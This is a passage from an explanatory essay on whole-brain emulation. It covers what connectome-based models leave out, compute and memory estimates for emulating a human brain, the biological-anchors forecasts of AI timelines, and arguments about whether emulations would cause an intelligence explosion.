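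These results suggest that modelling human neurons as points would discard a lot of their behaviour. Nobody knows how much of that behaviour matters for what a person thinks or does. An emulation would not necessarily need a deep network for every neuron, because a computer can also directly run the detailed neuron models that the networks were imitating.

### Signals outside the wiring

Neuromodulators and peptides can spread through the fluid between cells and affect neurons that have no synapse with the cell that released them. To test how much this matters in the worm, Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light in 113 worms and filmed the calcium signals in the other neurons. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head, and found 1,310 in which activating one neuron reliably affected the other.

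They compared the results with a simulation based on the worm's wiring, which took connection strengths from synapse counts and signs from gene activity. Pairs with strong predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but across all pairs R² was below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair. When the group adjusted the strengths and signs to fit the measurements, without adding connections, the match improved but was still poor.

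Signals outside the synapses explained part of the gap. The neuron RID has few, weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation predicted would stay quiet. These responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms that could not release peptides normally. The wiring also predicted activity somewhat better in the mutants than in ordinary worms. The group found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only through signals outside the synapses, some of them in less than a second.

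One limitation of the experiment is that the worms were immobilised, and their genetic modifications made them much less active than normal worms even when free to move. Some of the simulation's errors could also come from its assumptions about timing and other properties. But many directly connected pairs of neurons showed no response, and that discrepancy doesn't depend on the simulation. Peptides may also matter less for fast signalling in large brains, where they take longer to diffuse.

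Biologists can map some of these signals indirectly. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* matches the neurons that release dopamine, serotonin and similar chemicals with neurons that have receptors for them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* does the same for peptides and finds a dense network with no single centre. Such maps show which neurons could respond, but an emulation would also need data on how much of each chemical is present from moment to moment.

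Glia may do some of the computing too. Mu, Bennett and colleagues put zebrafish larvae in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward (*Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, 2019). Calcium built up in certain glia with each failed attempt until the fish gave up. When the researchers disabled these cells, the fish kept trying. A model with only neurons could reproduce this behaviour only through a different mechanism.

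### Frozen weights

Most brain models can't learn because their connection strengths, or weights, never change. In a real brain, activity can strengthen or weaken a synapse for a few seconds, while other changes build up over minutes or hours and can last for years. Synapses also form and disappear, so the wiring map is out of date within weeks.

A common model of the slower changes depends on the timing of spikes. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens by

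`Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ)`

where Δt is the time between the spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ is often about 20 milliseconds. A gap of 10 milliseconds produces 61% of the maximum change, and a gap of 60 milliseconds only 5%. If the receiving neuron fires first, the synapse weakens instead.

Biologists worked out rules like this mostly by applying artificial patterns of spikes to brain slices and cell cultures. Different kinds of synapse follow different rules, and a neuromodulator such as dopamine can determine whether a synapse changes at all. Sleep, stress and gene activity also affect what an animal remembers. Nobody has a full set of rules that works for natural activity in any mammal's brain.

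A wiring map can't supply the rules by which synapses change, because imaging destroys the tissue and so shows each synapse at only one moment. Microscopes can follow some labelled synapses in a living mouse for weeks, but they can't record all the activity that caused the changes. Modellers therefore tend to leave plasticity out. Their simulations might hold information for a few seconds in circulating activity, but they can't form lasting memories. They also can't learn new skills, which many people with severe amnesia can still do.

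Adding a poor learning rule to a model can be worse than adding none. Suppose a synapse strengthens whenever its two neurons fire together. The stronger synapse makes them fire together more often, which strengthens it further, and its weight grows exponentially unless something stops it. Real neurons limit this growth in several ways, and a model must include those limits too. In the two-neuron circuit, a learning rule that raised w from 0.9 to 1.1 would turn a graded response into a switch.

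The best-understood exception is the fly's mushroom body. Its Kenyon cells respond to odours, and their synapses onto output neurons weaken if dopamine arrives while the cells are active. Because this rule is fairly simple and biologists know which dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment, modellers can build a model of the mushroom body that learns. The simulated fly that played *Doom* used such a rule but showed no sign of learning.

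### Many settings, one rhythm

Very different values can produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. Adjusting the missing values until the model behaves like the animal may therefore not find the correct ones.

The classic demonstration uses the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of a crab's or lobster's stomach. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes the standard model, in which three cells joined by seven inhibitory synapses fire bursts in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the synapse strengths and the mixture of ion channels. Many versions with widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

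Later studies found the same in other models. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes simplified pyloric circuits. Their neurons started and stopped firing in the same order in every circuit, although 7 of the 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of the allowed range. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* (2025) compares four models of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories distinct. The four performed about equally well, although in one an entire class of neurons, the mossy cells, never fired.

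Degeneracy partly helps emulation, because a modeller doesn't have to find one exact combination of settings to get a working circuit. But settings that produce the same behaviour under one condition can produce different behaviour under another. In the two-neuron circuit, a drive of 1 with w = 0.5 and a drive of 1.2 with w = 0.8 both give a steady rate of 2/3. If a neuromodulator then strengthens all inhibition by half, the first circuit has w = 0.75 and stays balanced, while the second has w = 1.2 and becomes a switch.

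Real circuits can hide such differences too. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) points out that neurons that behave the same way in isolation can respond very differently to the same disturbance. An emulation fitted to a person's brain while they were calm and rested might therefore go wrong under stress. It could also behave like a healthy human brain without being a copy of that person's.

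### Whether recordings can settle it

The wiring map reduces the number of possible settings, and recordings should reduce it further. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many neurons a modeller would need to record. They created an artificial "teacher" network and a "student" network with the same connections but unknown neuron properties. The connections alone often left many patterns of activity possible. According to the summary of this theory in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove this ambiguity.

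This is one of the most encouraging results for emulation, because nobody can record every neuron in a large brain. But the student started with the teacher's exact connection strengths, while a real modeller has only synapse counts, and even those are incomplete in the finished fly maps. The recordings would also have to come from the brain being copied, or from one similar enough to share its neuron properties.

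Recordings without a map are much less reliable. In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues built two artificial circuits that add up an input over time. One stores the running total through feedback, while the other passes activity along a chain. For each circuit, they fitted a model to recordings from 5% of the neurons. Both models reproduced the recordings extremely well, but both used feedback, which was wrong for the chain. A wiring map could help rule out this kind of mistake.

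More realistic models have similar problems. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (2026) describes a model of mouse visual cortex trained to match recorded activity. Removing the biological limits on synapse strengths barely changed how well the model matched the recordings, but it changed which neurons connected most strongly. In one layer, excitatory neurons had connected most strongly to neurons that respond to movement in the same direction. Without the limits, they connected most strongly to neurons tuned to different orientations.

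Fitting large models is becoming easier. *Jaxley* (2025) describes software that adjusted about 55,000 channel properties and 51,000 synapse strengths at once, until a network of realistic neurons could recognise handwritten digits. The neurons had the shapes of real hippocampal cells, but those cells never did this task in an animal, so the fitted values are not evidence of the cells' real properties. Emulation still lacks enough measurements to fit models to. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend experiments that activate or silence chosen neurons, because observing a brain often isn't enough to distinguish between models.

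### The argument that copying needs no understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap argues that people could avoid some of these problems by emulating a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need a description of its parts, the connections between them, and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. A computer that applied those rules accurately would reproduce the brain's behaviour, just as someone can copy a book in a language they can't read.

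In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested a related idea on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors. A simulation built from this map could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

Jonas and Kording then studied the simulated chip with standard methods from neuroscience. When they removed one transistor at a time, 1,565 removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped only some of them. The transistors that only *Donkey Kong* needed performed simple operations, such as parts of an addition, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that they were specialised for the game. Neither this test nor the other analyses revealed how the processor was organised.

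The study is often cited as a warning that more data will not automatically explain the brain, but it also supports Sandberg and Bostrom's claim that function follows from well-understood parts. The map produced a perfect working copy of the chip, even though the analyses failed to explain it, because engineers already knew exactly what a transistor does. The brain's parts are not yet well understood. The chip has one type of transistor, which always responds to the same input in the same way, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and their responses are partly random.

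### What the fly models add

Supporters of emulation can reply that some simulations work without most of the missing information. The 2024 fly model predicted most of the neurons that trigger feeding, and the trained model of the fly's visual system matched recordings from real flies. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) argue in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* that training a mapped network in this way works best when each neuron connects to few others, as is usual in brains, because the wiring then leaves fewer ways the network could work.

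These successes show that wiring can be enough to answer particular questions, but flies may be an unusually favourable case. Mineault explains that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring largely determines their function, whereas learning plays a greater part in the mammalian cortex. Training a model on a task also doesn't always find the right mechanism. Among Lappalainen's 50 trained models, two groups had almost the same average error (5.297 and 5.316), but T4c neurons preferred opposite directions of motion in the two groups.

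Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, tested how far conclusions about fly wiring depend on guesses about the neurons' unmeasured properties. One model used the mushroom body's learning rule to remember whether each of 60 odours was good or bad. Liu compared the real wiring with versions in which the Kenyon cells had swapped identities. The real wiring scored 9 percentage points higher than these versions when the unmeasured properties were tuned freely, but 9 points lower when they were limited to values consistent with recordings from living flies.

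Most of the difference came from one number, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a particular subtype. Imaging suggests this share is about 44%, and at that value the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be wrong. Other conclusions were more robust. Keeping reward and punishment signals separate improved learning however Liu tuned the model, and the fly's compass always needed the real wiring to keep its direction signal steady. The wiring clearly determines some functions, but it is hard to predict which ones without measurements of the neurons.

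### Whether the premises hold

The argument for copying a brain without understanding it assumes that an emulation can ignore everything below some level of detail. This is plausible, because brains have to work despite constant molecular noise. Surgeons can also cool patients until electrical activity in the brain stops, and the patients generally keep their memories when they recover. Long-term memories therefore do not depend on continuous activity, and a preserved brain could in principle contain them. But Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts still disagree about whether an emulation would need only neurons and their connections or also individual molecules.

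Sandberg and Bostrom's approach also requires measuring the necessary details. A protein's effect can depend on small chemical changes to it, and Kording and colleagues warn that current antibodies may miss some of these changes and that others may disappear after death. Even with a complete inventory of molecules, researchers might not be able to predict how a synapse will change.

The remaining worry is that small errors could add up. Random errors tend to cancel. If a neuron has 1,000 equally strong inputs and a modeller's estimate of each is off by 50% in a random direction, the total is off by only about 1.6%. Artificial networks also keep working when engineers round their weights to much lower precision. But if the error is systematic and every estimate is 10% too high, the total is 10% too high as well. In the two-neuron circuit, that is enough to raise the estimate of w above 1 when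 its true value is 0.95.

Learning could make errors much worse, because a wrong weight changes the activity, which then changes other weights. A weight that grew by an unwanted 1% a day would be about 38 times its correct size after a year. An emulation has to stay within the range of behaviour the original brain could have produced, but it doesn't have to match every spike, since a real brain never responds to the same event in exactly the same way twice. Nobody has shown that a model can stay within that range for long while it learns.

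Correcting these errors would probably take some understanding after all. If an emulation failed to recognise a face, its builders would need to work out whether the map was wrong, a molecule was missing or the neuron model was too simple. Kording and colleagues see this as a serious practical risk. Their view carries weight because several of them, including Shiu and Januszewski, build brain maps and simulations.

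One proposal is to learn the missing properties from examples. Researchers would measure how a synapse or neuron responds to controlled disturbances, then image the same tissue with molecular labels. A program would learn to predict the responses from the images and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. It would need examples from hundreds of types of synapse and cell, but once trained, it could estimate these properties across a whole brain that nobody had recorded from.

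The necessary datasets do not yet exist. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where scientists can control the light going in, record the spikes coming out and identify most of the cell types. They say the programme fails if the method can't predict what a retina does from its structure.

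## How much computing a human brain would take

Even with a complete map of the brain, researchers would need a computer powerful enough to run it. How powerful depends on whether the aim is to emulate the brain, which means following its internal steps, or only to match its abilities. Matching its abilities could take far less computing power, because the machine would not have to work the way a brain does.

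The second problem is that the brain can show how much computing would be enough for human abilities, but not the least that would be needed. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares this to building a brick bridge when the only bridge you know is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, and that number should be enough, but a better design might need fewer.

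Estimates of both kinds usually come in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second. A single operation is a FLOP.

### Where the spread comes from

A quick way to get a figure is to count the spikes that arrive at synapses:

`10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1–100 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁴–10¹⁶ FLOP/s`

One operation is enough to add a synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's input. A hundred operations are enough to model synapses whose strength depends on how recently they were active.

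Many simulators instead advance in fixed steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds, and update every synapse at every step. The more detailed of two models considered by Zanichelli and colleagues has about 170 trillion synapses, each needing about 8 operations per update:

`1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 updates per second × 8 FLOP = 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s`

This figure is at least a thousand times the earlier one, but most of the extra computation adds very little. A synapse that receives one spike a second has new input in only one of every 10,000 updates. The other updates just calculate how far the effect of the last spike has faded.

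A program can avoid this by waiting for the next spike and then calculating all the fading at once, since it follows a known curve:

`x(t) = x(0) e^(−t/τ)`

An update of this kind takes about 100 operations. At one spike a second, the computation needed for the synapses falls 800-fold, to 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Neurons benefit much less, because one with 2,000 synapses receives a spike about every half a millisecond and rarely has a quiet period to skip. Detailed neuron models also have no simple formula for jumping ahead. The survey's model divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels, and 86 billion such neurons need about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is 2% of the original total, but about 95% of the total once the synapses are simulated efficiently. The whole calculation therefore needs about 44 times less computing. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a saving of several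 orders of magnitude even for this model, which is hard to reconcile with their own figure for the computing each neuron needs.

### From spikes to molecules

The level of detail matters even more than the method of updating. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a separate estimate for each level, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces several of them.

| Source | What the computer has to reproduce | FLOP/s |
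|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Human abilities, by any method | 10¹³–10¹⁷, with a central guess of 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | A network of simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | Five-compartment neurons, with synapses that vary with recent use | about 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Electrical activity in about 10,000 compartments per neuron | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | The chemistry of metabolism in each compartment | 10²⁵ |

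The roadmap's full range is much wider, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for one that tracks single molecules. Its figure for simple spiking neurons may be too low by its own assumptions, because 10¹⁵ connections, each needing 10 operations per step at 1,000 steps a second, would take 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when $1 million would buy enough computing for each level. For simple spiking neurons, their optimistic date was 2019, and their more cautious date, based on the price of ordinary computers, was 2042. El Capitan performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If it cost about $600 million, a typical price for such machines according to Zanichelli and colleagues, each million dollars bought about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, around 350 times less than simple spiking neurons would require.

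Nobody can choose the right row of the table yet, because nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy needs. If it needs detail down to the level of metabolism, running the model in real time would take a machine about 6 million times as fast as El Capitan. A slower computer with enough memory could run the same model, but it would take longer.

### What would be enough for human abilities

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for his report, which he wrote for a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He relied most on counting the signals that pass between cells, since whatever happens inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals it sends. His range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s allows for 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike, and up to a million operations a second per neuron to determine when it fires.

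Carlsmith assumed that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, which is lower than many estimates. At 4 spikes a second, with all his other inputs at their highest, the total would be 4 × 10¹⁷ floating-point operations a second. He says it could take much more, about 10²¹, to replace every neuron with the deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one.

Another method scales up from a task computers can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes about a billion calculations a second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second. But the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, including adapting to changing light and anticipating motion. Applying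 the same scaling to deep networks that predict the retina's output more accurately gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰.

Carlsmith tried this with the visual cortex too. An efficient image classifier uses about 10⁹ FLOP per picture, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at the ten pictures a second that a person can recognise. He guessed that matching people fully would take 100 times more, and that the task occupies between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity:

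`10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10¹⁵–10¹⁶ FLOP/s`

The agreement with his other figures is less reassuring than it looks, because he describes both guesses as very made-up.

Physics sets a rough upper limit on the brain's computing. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, even an ideal computer running on the same power could do at most that many operations a second. The brain may not compute by erasing bits, so this is not a strict limit on it, but several of the experts were confident that it performs far fewer operations than this.

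As another check, AI Impacts estimated how many spikes cross the brain's synapses each second and multiplied that number by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in eight leading supercomputers, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not vet this estimate, and it assumes that the ratio is similar in brains and supercomputers.

Overall, he thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. AI Impacts quotes a lower estimate from the engineer Eric Drexler, who claims that systems at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. Drexler's estimate compares narrow AI tasks with narrow neural ones, so it has the same weakness as the retina estimates, because a program may match the part of the job that engineers understand and miss the rest.

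### Why memory runs out before arithmetic

A single modern graphics processor can do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or more, so a small cluster can reach Carlsmith's central figure. For an emulation, moving and storing data is harder than doing the arithmetic.

Chipmakers have increased the speed of arithmetic much faster than the speed of memory or of the links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for the rate at which chips read memory and 1.4-fold for the links. Over 20 years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold for arithmetic, 110-fold for reading memory and 29-fold for the links. Memory capacity has lagged too. The supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has 540 times the memory.

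Memory speed severely limits brain models because they do so little computation with each number they read. In the survey's detailed model, a synapse occupies about 16 bytes and needs about 8 operations per update, or half an operation per byte. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, can do about 22 ordinary operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so its arithmetic circuits would be idle about 98% of the time. AI companies reduce this problem by using each weight for many inputs at once, but an emulated brain has only its own input to process.

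If every synapse were updated at every step, about 200,000 H100s could do the arithmetic in real time, but reading the data fast enough would take about 9 million. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive removes most of this memory traffic. If neurons fire once a second and each arriving spike requires 64 bytes, 3,600 H100s could handle the traffic at their peak memory speed. But the synapses are scattered across memory, and chips typically reach only 10% to 30% of their peak speed on such reads. The simulation would therefore need 12,000 to 36,000 H100s, and proportionally more if neurons fire more often.

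The chips also have to exchange spikes, and with steps of 0.1 milliseconds they must coordinate 10,000 times for every second of brain activity. One delayed message can hold up the whole machine. This is one reason peak speeds don't reliably predict a cluster's actual speed, and why the Fudan group's human-scale simulation ran about 120 times slower than a brain, even with very simple neurons.

Updating synapses only when they are active does not reduce the memory needed, because the computer still has to store the state of the silent ones. A fly brain fits comfortably on one processor, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would need 1 to 3 petabytes. The upper figure is close to the 2.7 petabytes needed to store 170 trillion synapses at 16 bytes each.

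The estimate for a mouse is 1 to 2 terabytes and 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which would require a fairly small cluster. Both figures imply around 100 billion synapses. If the whole mouse brain is as densely connected as the pieces of cortex that neuroscientists have mapped, it has at least twice that many, so the true requirement is probably higher.

### How many chips

A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong estimates that running a human emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or their equivalent, with memory as the limiting factor. It puts the state of the synapses at 3 to 5 petabytes, which includes extra variables for long-term learning. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so

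`3–5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 37,500–62,500 chips`

Only the top of the memo's range is consistent with this. For its central figure of 20,000 chips, the synapses would have to fit into about 2 petabytes, and for its lowest figure, about 1 petabyte. To reach either size, engineers would have to store numbers less precisely and delete many of the weakest synapses, perhaps 50% to 90% of them. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain simulation still works after such cuts. Deleting weak synapses also conflicts with the aim of copying a particular brain, because later learning might have strengthened them.

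Newer chips have more memory, so the same petabytes would fit on fewer of them. But the total memory needed could grow. A highly detailed neuron model might need hundreds of compartments instead of five, and neither the survey nor the memo allows for glia or neuromodulators. The survey also leaves out the computing needed to fit the model to recordings, because nobody has a reliable estimate of it.

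Zanichelli and colleagues compare a human emulation with Colossus, xAI's cluster, which had 100,000 H100s at the time and a theoretical peak of over 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That peak comes from circuits built for AI's large multiplications, and a brain model can't use those circuits. The chips' general-purpose circuits would provide about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at standard precision, half of what the step-by-step version needs. If the model were updated only when spikes arrive, Colossus could easily handle the arithmetic. It would also have enough memory, even without deleting synapses. A machine of roughly the right size for this model therefore already exists, but there is no measured human brain to run on it.

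### From brain estimates to dates for AI

Forecasters used the same numbers to predict when AI would reach human level, long before anyone could attempt an emulation. Moravec scaled up from the retina to estimate that the brain runs at about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶. Both then extended the trend in computer prices to estimate when a machine that powerful would be affordable.

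Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy this much computing by about 2020. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a $10,000 processor reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 10¹³ per $1,000, which is 2,000 times less than Kurzweil expected. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognised that the hardware would also need software, and they had further arguments for why the software would follow.

AI developers obtain much of that software by training, which means running a system repeatedly on data or in practice tasks while adjusting its weights. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, played about 5 million games of Go against itself. Training therefore takes far more computing than using the finished system for a second, and a forecast has to include it.

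In a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Her framework treats computing as the main bottleneck, according to Epoch AI. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI with 2020 methods, reduced that amount each year to allow for better algorithms, and compared it with how much computing a developer could afford. The forecast date is when a developer could first afford the required amount.

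She estimated the amount of training using six comparisons with biology. The first three are based on the computing a human brain does while growing up, the computing done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, and the size of the genome. The other three, to which she gave most of the weight, use a hypothetical neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. They differ in their "horizon", which is how much experience the network needs before its performance can be judged. If each lesson takes a year of experience instead of a second, training on the same number of lessons takes about 30 million times as much computing.

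### One anchor worked through

The childhood comparison, known as the lifetime anchor, is the easiest to calculate. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so with Carlsmith's central figure

`10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10⁸ s ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP`

In June 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. That is about 20 times the computing in this 30-year upbringing. GPT-4 could reproduce more facts than any person, but it could not do most of the jobs a 30-year-old can learn.

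So computing on the scale of a human upbringing was not enough with the methods of the time. This doesn't prove that 10¹⁵ is too low. The training may have used computing less efficiently than a brain does, or relied on worse material. A baby also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and the lifetime anchor leaves out the computing that evolution required.

The comparison also depends heavily on which estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is used. Carlsmith's full range gives 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 years, and GPT-4's training used less than the top of that range. The step-by-step emulation's 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s gives about 10²⁸ FLOP over the same period, but that would be a strange target for AI training because most of those operations update synapses that have received no spike.

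GPT-4 also did not pass the anchor as Cotra used it. The French AI safety centre CeSIA puts her lifetime anchor at about 10²⁷ FLOP, with a median of about 10²⁸ because engineered systems are usually less efficient than natural ones. GPT-4 fell short of these amounts by factors of 50 and 500. Cotra also gave the anchor a weight of only 5%, so her overall forecast depends little on whether it was right.

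### The argument over the anchors

Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews the case made by the best-known critic, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued that the amount of computing biology uses is nearly irrelevant to how much a differently designed machine would need. A new method can also suddenly reduce the computing required, as the transformer (the design behind today's language models) did for many tasks, so estimates that assume steady progress may miss the most important changes.

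Defenders reply that the anchors can still limit how long human-level AI could take. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* argues that if computing is the main obstacle, and AI companies are not much worse than nature at turning it into intelligence, they should succeed by the time they have as much computing as nature used. A better method would only bring the date forward. The argument is valid, but its second assumption is doubtful for any anchor based on childhood alone, as GPT-4 suggests. Evolution is a safer bound because it includes the computing needed to design the brain. But evolution also had a whole natural world in which to test its designs, and simulating a rich enough substitute could take far more computing than simulating the nervous systems.

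Cotra's median forecast was around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges her premises impressively accurate but her conclusion about twenty years too late. In a passage from it quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, he writes that Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She had expected better methods to halve the computing requirement every two or three years. Alexander puts the actual improvement at 200% a year, which cuts the requirement by two-thirds annually.

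Such errors compound quickly. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing needed for training by a factor of 4, while a threefold annual improvement cuts it by a factor of 243. The two results differ by a factor of 60, nearly as large as the difference between Carlsmith's central estimate and the top of his range. Alexander's figure supports part of Yudkowsky's objection, since progress in methods mattered more than the forecast allowed. But that rapid progress took place over several years, so it looks like a faster trend and not only a single jump.

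In 2022, well before the retrospective, Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. She did so partly because she had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and partly because AI that could automate AI research would meet her standard even if it could not yet do every other job.

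## Whether a copied brain would set off a singularity

Forecasts like Cotra's use the brain only as a yardstick for other machines. A working copy of a human brain would itself be a human-level machine, and the argument that it would set off an intelligence explosion starts there:

1. A working copy of a human brain could do the intellectual work the original could do.
2. Its owners could duplicate it, run it faster and edit it.
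3. Many fast copies could do research, including research on better copies and on the computers that run them.
4. Each improvement would therefore bring the next one sooner, and progress would accelerate.

The fourth step does not follow from the other three. More researchers usually make more discoveries, but progress accelerates only if those discoveries add research capacity faster than new discoveries get harder to make.

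### From a copy to an explosion

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that machines can have human-level intelligence because the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would behave intelligently. He sets aside whether the emulation would be conscious, because a machine with the same outputs as a brain would change the world whether or not it was conscious.

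Chalmers is less sure that emulation would lead beyond human-level intelligence. That step requires what he calls an extendible method, one that developers can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. A learning algorithm probably qualifies, but emulation may not, because making an accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it smarter. Emulations could still help by running faster, working in large groups or showing researchers how thinking works, but some other method would have to produce the extra intelligence.

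Even an extendible method can produce smaller gains with each generation. Chalmers considers a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to no more than about 21%, however many generations follow. A steady 10% gain per generation would instead increase intelligence a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers finds steady gains plausible, and thinks an explosion is more likely to fail because people or machines choose not to pursue it than because the gains shrink.

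Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the condition as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary, gives as

`rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance`

Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall after the first human-level emulation, because its developers could then edit software instead of scanning more tissue, and could organise the copies in new ways. He expects diminishing returns to set in later. For machine intelligence in general, he thinks going from human level to far beyond it would probably take between minutes and years.

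One reason the summary gives for doubting that a copied brain would set off a singularity is that machines must do most of the work before their own improvement speeds things up much. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, the company would save only 0.05% of that working time. A few emulations working in a large research industry would have a similarly small effect.

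The economist Robin Hanson expects explosive growth without much gain in intelligence. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that developers won't understand emulated brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks. But a factory that makes computers would, in effect, also make workers. In today's economy machines multiply faster than skilled people, so each extra machine adds less. A common textbook model shows the effect:

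`output = A × capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)`

In a growth model with technology held fixed, doubling capital alone raises output by 26%, while doubling both capital and labour doubles it. Brain emulations would let capital and labour grow as fast as factories could produce them, until land or raw materials ran short.

Hanson estimates that such an economy would double every few weeks, based on past growth and on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass. His earlier essay *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015) gives doubling times of roughly 250,000 years for the forager economy, 1,000 for farming and 15 for industry. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and 67-fold with industry, and monthly doubling would speed it up another 180-fold. Two transitions are weak evidence for predicting a third. The argument from factory-made labour is stronger, but as Hanson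 says, it holds only if renting an emulation costs substantially less than keeping a person alive.

### Which obstacle falls last

How suddenly emulations would change the world depends partly on what had held up their development. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the claim that cheap computing will soon bring human-level AI. Sandberg summarises the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

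If computing power is the last obstacle, developers will build the first human-level machine as soon as they can afford one. It will use nearly all their hardware, so they can add copies only as fast as they can obtain more. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will keep getting cheaper while they search for the right program. When they find it, they can immediately run many copies, or a few very fast ones. This surplus of computing power is called a hardware overhang. Salamon (2011) also lists having fast hardware before the software is ready as a reason to expect a rapid transition. Shulman and Sandberg conclude that an early singularity would start gradually and a late one suddenly.

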